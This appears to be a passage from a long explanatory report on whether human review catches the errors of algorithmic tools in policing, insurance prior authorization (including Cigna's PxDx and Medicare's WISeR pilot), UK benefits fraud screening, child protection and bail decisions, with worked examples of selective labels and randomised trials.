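A false alert can also be hard to correct in person. In February 2024, one led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge. Thompson says they held him for nearly half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. This new evidence should have settled the question, but evidence helps only if officers trust it over the alert, and automation bias makes that less likely.

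### When the follow-up itself can do harm

Premise 1, that people can list and count the errors, applies fairly well to gun detection and live face recognition, because these tools either raise an alarm or do not. But a count of false alarms doesn't distinguish a brief bag search from a stop at gunpoint, so people also need to keep a separate record of what the police did after each alert.

Premise 3 is partly met. The Metropolitan Police has measured false alerts in real use, and Baltimore County has at least counted how often its alerts needed the police. Sensitivity to guns is much harder to measure because real guns are rare. Schools would need to stage tests with replica guns in realistic positions, such as half inside a bag or at the far end of a badly lit corridor.

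Premise 2 does not hold for weapon detection. A missed gun is the most harmful error, and no person checks most of the scenes that produce no alert. An eye clinic that misses slowly developing retinopathy can rely on catching it the next year, but a school cannot rely on a later check to catch a gun. False alarms are also more dangerous than in medicine. Armed officers who respond to one may recognize the mistake, as a specialist would, but a frightened teenager could be hurt before they do.

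At Kenwood, premise 4 held only in part. People could tell from the images that there was no threat, but their decision did not bind everyone who could call the police. In the Detroit arrests, the check was poor because the witnesses judged the same resemblance as the software. Premise 6 also failed in those arrests, because detectives treated a lead as proof, much as some doctors have treated a stroke alert as a diagnosis.

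Premise 5 needs to be restated here. In eye screening, the main danger is that the follow-up never happens, but at Kenwood it happened after the reviewers had canceled it. A safe design must therefore be able to cancel a follow-up as reliably as it starts one.

The follow-up also has to begin with the least harmful check. In the example of 10,000 people, even if reviewers did very well, dismissing 99 of the 100 false alarms and keeping the real one, one of the two remaining alerts would still concern an innocent person. Officers who know this could keep their distance and look for a weapon before drawing their own, unless they have other evidence of an immediate threat.

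## Insurance, public services, child protection and courts

Insurers, benefits offices, child-protection agencies and courts can't count their tools' errors the way researchers did for IDx-DR, because they can't always find out whether a decision was right. Officers who search a bag learn whether it held a gun, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court if released.

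### When the decision hides the outcome

Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the correct answer for a case, and here the decision determines which cases get one. Abuse may stay hidden if an agency does not investigate a family. When a judge detains a defendant, no label exists, even a hidden one, because the defendant was never released.

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants, and judges release 700 of them and detain 300. The numbers are invented.

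| | Released, then rearrested | Released, not rearrested | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers "high risk" | 30 | 70 | 200 |
| Tool answers "low risk" | 60 | 540 | 100 |

The tool flagged 30 of the 90 released defendants who were rearrested, a sensitivity of 33%. But if all 100 of the detained "low risk" defendants would have reoffended and none of the detained "high risk" ones would, the true sensitivity is 30 of 190, or 16%. If all 200 of the detained "high risk" defendants would have reoffended and none of the "low risk" ones would, it is 230 of 290, or 79%, and a larger sample would not narrow this range.

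The Manila tuberculosis project also had missing outcomes, but it could have tested a random sample of the people its software cleared. To learn its own missing outcomes, a court would have to release a random sample of the people its judges consider dangerous.

Even the outcomes that institutions do record may be poor labels. Arrest records can include innocent people and omit offenders the police never caught. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool to help its staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The tool predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. If the county has removed some children needlessly, the tool can score well by predicting that it will do so again. Labels in insurance are even weaker, since two competent doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs an injection.

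### Software may approve, but only a clinician may refuse

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health insurers may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law still lets software approve requests.

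Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) notes that several states require a licensed physician to make the final denial, but the wording of the newer laws varies. In Nebraska, AI must not be the "sole basis" for a denial, so an insurer might argue that a doctor's signature is enough. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law describes the reviewer's job in the most detail. Since July 2026, it has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

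None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. They also generally do not cover employers that pay for their workers' care directly, as many large US companies do.

Human sign-off can involve very little review, as a dispute about the insurer Cigna shows. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks the code for a test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If the codes do not match, a company doctor signs the refusal. Internal records showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took 10 seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

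Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it.

The last point matters because a refused bill does less harm than a refused operation, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. The reply also does not explain what the doctor's signature added. If the doctors did not open the files, they could not have caught any of the software's errors. Appeals would not have caught many either, since Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal. Many states already required a doctor to review such refusals, but requiring a doctor to decide did not ensure that anyone examined the case.

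Raza, Gerke and Silcox write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (2026) that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have increased, particularly in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US government insurance for older and disabled people.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office, explains that doctors can ask for approval in advance or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

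A private contractor in each state uses AI to help review the requests. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a page from Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, describes the same rule as California's: AI may approve a request but not refuse it, and a physician reviews every refusal.

Early figures suggest that the physicians exercise their own judgment. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Of every 1,000 requests, about 380 would therefore reach a physician, who would approve 220 and refuse 160. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the head of Oklahoma's contractor says it approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the rest to a physician and a nurse.

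These rates do not show whether the 160 refusals were right. Private Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but WISeR deliberately covers services that Medicare already distrusted, so we would expect a lower approval rate. Sources differ on who makes the final decision. An unnamed engineer at one contractor told Think Global Health that government staff do, whereas GAO describes Medicare's payment processors as acting on the contractor's decision.

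Reports of the number of refusals also differ, and nobody has explained why. The digital-rights group EFF sued for the programme's records and received about 1,000 pages. It reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives 5,944 refusals by two contractors, also citing about 1,000 pages from the lawsuit.

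#### Paying the reviewer for refusals

WISeR's contractors earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend, up to 20% according to Terzo. The companies that normally review Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of the review, whatever they decide.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has two safeguards against needless refusals. Its *WISeR Payment Methodology* says that contractors receive nothing for refusals overturned on appeal. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF.

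The first safeguard works only if people appeal. Terzo cites figures showing that in Medicare Advantage in 2024, nine in ten refusals went unchallenged and four in five appeals succeeded. At those rates, a WISeR contractor would lose its payment for about 8 of every 100 refusals. If 40 of the 100 were wrong, it would still be paid for 32 wrongful refusals. The clinicians who are supposed to catch wrongful refusals work for companies that profit from them, though this does not prove that any contractor refuses care for money.

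#### Delay without a refusal

Contractors are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona contractor that it had sent no decision letters. The New Jersey contractor took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and a rushed start. Virtix says its average time fell from a peak of nearly nine days to about half a day by the eleventh week.

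Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

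Curry eventually got his injection, so a count of wrongful refusals would not include him. California's law at least mentions delay, but requiring a clinician to sign each refusal does not speed up decisions.

The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Automatic approval is a sensible default if wrongful refusals are the worse error, but it did not prevent the delays. In March, Ohio doctors complained that patients in pain had waited weeks for an answer.

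#### Fewer injections, for better or worse

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises the first study of WISeR's effects, which compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer spinal injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services. The gap was widest in the first three months.

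Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes behind the results.

| | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The services in the last row did not need approval anywhere, so they provide a useful check. Their use changed by a similar amount in both groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pilot therefore probably caused most of the drop in the other two rows, though a gap of seven points means other causes may have contributed.

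Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. This is the selective-labels problem again, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done with an injection they never had. Researchers could compare later pain, painkiller use and surgery in the two groups of states, which would at least show whether patients in the pilot were worse off on average.

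Some of the drop probably comes from doctors who decided that a request was not worth the paperwork. No clinician reviews those cases, because no request was submitted.

Congress may end the WISeR pilot before anyone has the answer. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up its repeal. As of early December 2026, the pilot was running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, according to Hanson.

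### A person decides, but software chooses whose claim to question

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An official then reviews each flagged claim, and the department says a person always makes the final payment decision.

In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated groups differently. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to documents it later released to the campaign group Public Law Project. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person makes the decision.

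Human review can prevent wrongful refusals, but it comes too late to change who is investigated. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 honest claimants, and the model flags 2% of one group and 4% of the other. Even if officials clear everyone who was flagged, 200 honest people in the first group and 400 in the second will have had to wait for money they needed at once.

The review may also hide the model's mistakes about people it does not flag. If officials investigate only flagged claims, the department will find fraud only among those claims, and the groups the model flags most will appear to commit most of it. Officials could avoid this by also investigating a random sample of claims, without knowing which the model had flagged.

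Another of the department's systems, which picked out housing benefit claims for local councils to review, shows why premise 3 requires measurement in actual use. A pilot had suggested that 64% of the claims the system rated high risk would contain an error or fraud. Over the next three years only about a third did, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained. About 200,000 people had correct claims reviewed.

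### Child-protection workers who had the right records

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, the county's tool gives the case a risk score from 1 to 20. A hotline worker sees the score and decides whether to recommend an investigation. For a time, some of the data behind the scores was miscalculated because of a technical fault, which accidentally tested how people respond to wrong advice.

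*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with the ones the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This result is much better than those of the mammogram experiments.

The workers' access to other information probably explains the difference. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, points out that the workers could look up the family's correct history in the county's data systems. They also had the caller's account of what happened. A worker who reads about several earlier investigations has good reason to doubt a low score.

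However, the fault affected the tool's inputs, and workers could see the correct data. They may be worse at spotting errors the tool makes with correct data. The study was also not randomised, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways.

Workers also seem to have corrected some of the tool's racial disparity. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the Allegheny tool alone would have produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to about 9 points. The smaller gap does not prove that their decisions were better, because nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation.

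In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a trial in Colorado of a similar tool, in which they randomised whether the workers discussing a child's case could see the risk score. They encouraged workers who could see the score to check it and write it in their notes, but did not require them to.

Children came to less harm when the workers had access to the score. An earlier version of the paper reported about a third fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Such injuries are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The tool also reduced racial disparities among children with lower risk scores.

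The trial avoided much of the selective-labels problem because it used hospital records. A hospital treats an injured child whether or not the agency has investigated the family, so the researchers did not need the agency to discover the harm. The long-term effects are harder to measure because the agency made the tool available for every child once the trial ended.

The workers did not improve simply by following the score, and Grimon and Mills's analysis of the discussion notes suggests that having it let them concentrate more on the details of the allegation. If so, the tool helped because the workers could add their own assessment to the score, and an agency that relied on the score alone would lose that benefit.

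### Bail recommendations in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment at a defendant's first hearing. This tool uses the defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or be arrested again, and the court turns its scores into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return or require cash bail.

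A randomised trial can show how a tool changes the number of errors even when nobody can count them. Suppose *N* of every 1,000 defendants would be rearrested if the judge released them without cash bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. As before, the other numbers are invented.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
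| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 |
| Released without it, then rearrested | 140 | 130 |
| Given cash bail, would otherwise have been rearrested | *N* − 140 | *N* − 130 |
| Given cash bail needlessly | 440 − *N* | 410 − *N* |

The last row is the first minus the third. *N* cancels out when we compare the columns, leaving 10 fewer rearrests and 30 fewer needless demands for bail. The court still does not know how many demands were needless in total, but it knows that this tool helped, as long as the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

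In preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. The paper also suggests that the tool's recommendations are needlessly severe unless the county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful. Setting a threshold in medicine requires the same judgement about the relative harm of two errors.

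A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge went against them in just over 30% of cases. These disagreements seem to have been useful on the whole, because the tool alone would have done worse than the judge. The judge had the police account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers, while the tool used only the defendant's age and criminal record.

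### Judges who override the algorithm

Other studies are less favorable to judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large US city where judges could overrule a risk tool. To deal with selective labels, the researchers compared judges who received similar defendants but released different shares of them. Outcomes among the defendants a lenient judge released show roughly what would have happened if a stricter judge had released similar defendants instead of detaining them.

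They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic details of a case.

Starting in 2011, Kentucky lawmakers required judges to consider a risk assessment. Stevenson (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. These overrides widened a racial gap, whereas human discretion reduced one in Allegheny County.

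*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This weakens both the fear that judges will simply obey the tools and the hope that the tools will make judges much more accurate.

### Why the results differ

What reviewers knew about each case explains more of this pattern than the technology does. Allegheny's workers had the correct records, the best bail judges used facts that the algorithm lacked, and Cigna's doctors allegedly did not open patients' files. But having the information is not enough, since all the judges Angelova and colleagues studied could hear the facts of the case, and most still made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

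The reviewer needs time to find and use that information, and an average of 1.2 seconds is too short. Above some minimum, though, more time may add little. Bail hearings often last only a few minutes, but the Dane County judge still did better than the tool alone.

An institution's incentives affect which errors it wants its reviewers to catch. A child-protection agency fears both ignoring a report about a child who then dies and removing a child needlessly, so it has reason to look for both kinds of error. An insurer saves money when a wrongful refusal stands, and WISeR's contractors have a similar interest. CMS would weaken that interest if it paid them the cost of each review, as Medicare already does for its other reviewers. CMS could then check the refusals by sending a random sample to doctors who do not work for the contractors.

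These institutions could meet three of the four conditions for a real check (skill, time and authority) by hiring enough good staff and letting them disagree with the tool. The fourth condition, evidence beyond the tool's answer, depends partly on the task. A doctor can phone the colleague who requested a treatment, and a caseworker can visit a family, but no one can give a judge evidence of what a defendant will do next month.

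### Which premises carry over

Premise 2, which has a person check for the more harmful kind of error, fits these fields best, and the insurance laws apply it directly. But lawmakers have to define that error broadly enough to include harm from delays and investigations. A long delay can harm a patient in pain or a family without money as much as a refusal would, and an investigation can harm people even if it clears them.

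Premise 4 also holds here if reviewers have their own information and no financial reason to agree with the tool. Premise 5 is easier to meet than in eye screening because the insurer or agency does the review itself and does not need a patient to turn up. The review may still come too late, as it did for many of WISeR's patients.

Premise 1 holds only in part. People can list the possible errors of a bail tool as easily as those of an eye camera, but selective labels prevent them from counting all the errors that occur. Premise 6 is fragile for a related reason. An agency that starts treating a fraud score as evidence of guilt will rarely see the outcomes that would reveal its mistake.

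Premise 3 has to change because a court or an agency usually cannot measure a tool's sensitivity and specificity. It can instead randomise which cases come with the tool's answer and compare what happens to the people involved, using records that its own decisions do not control. Trials of this kind found a benefit in Colorado but none in Dane County. Cigna, WISeR and the UK benefits department have published no comparable trial.
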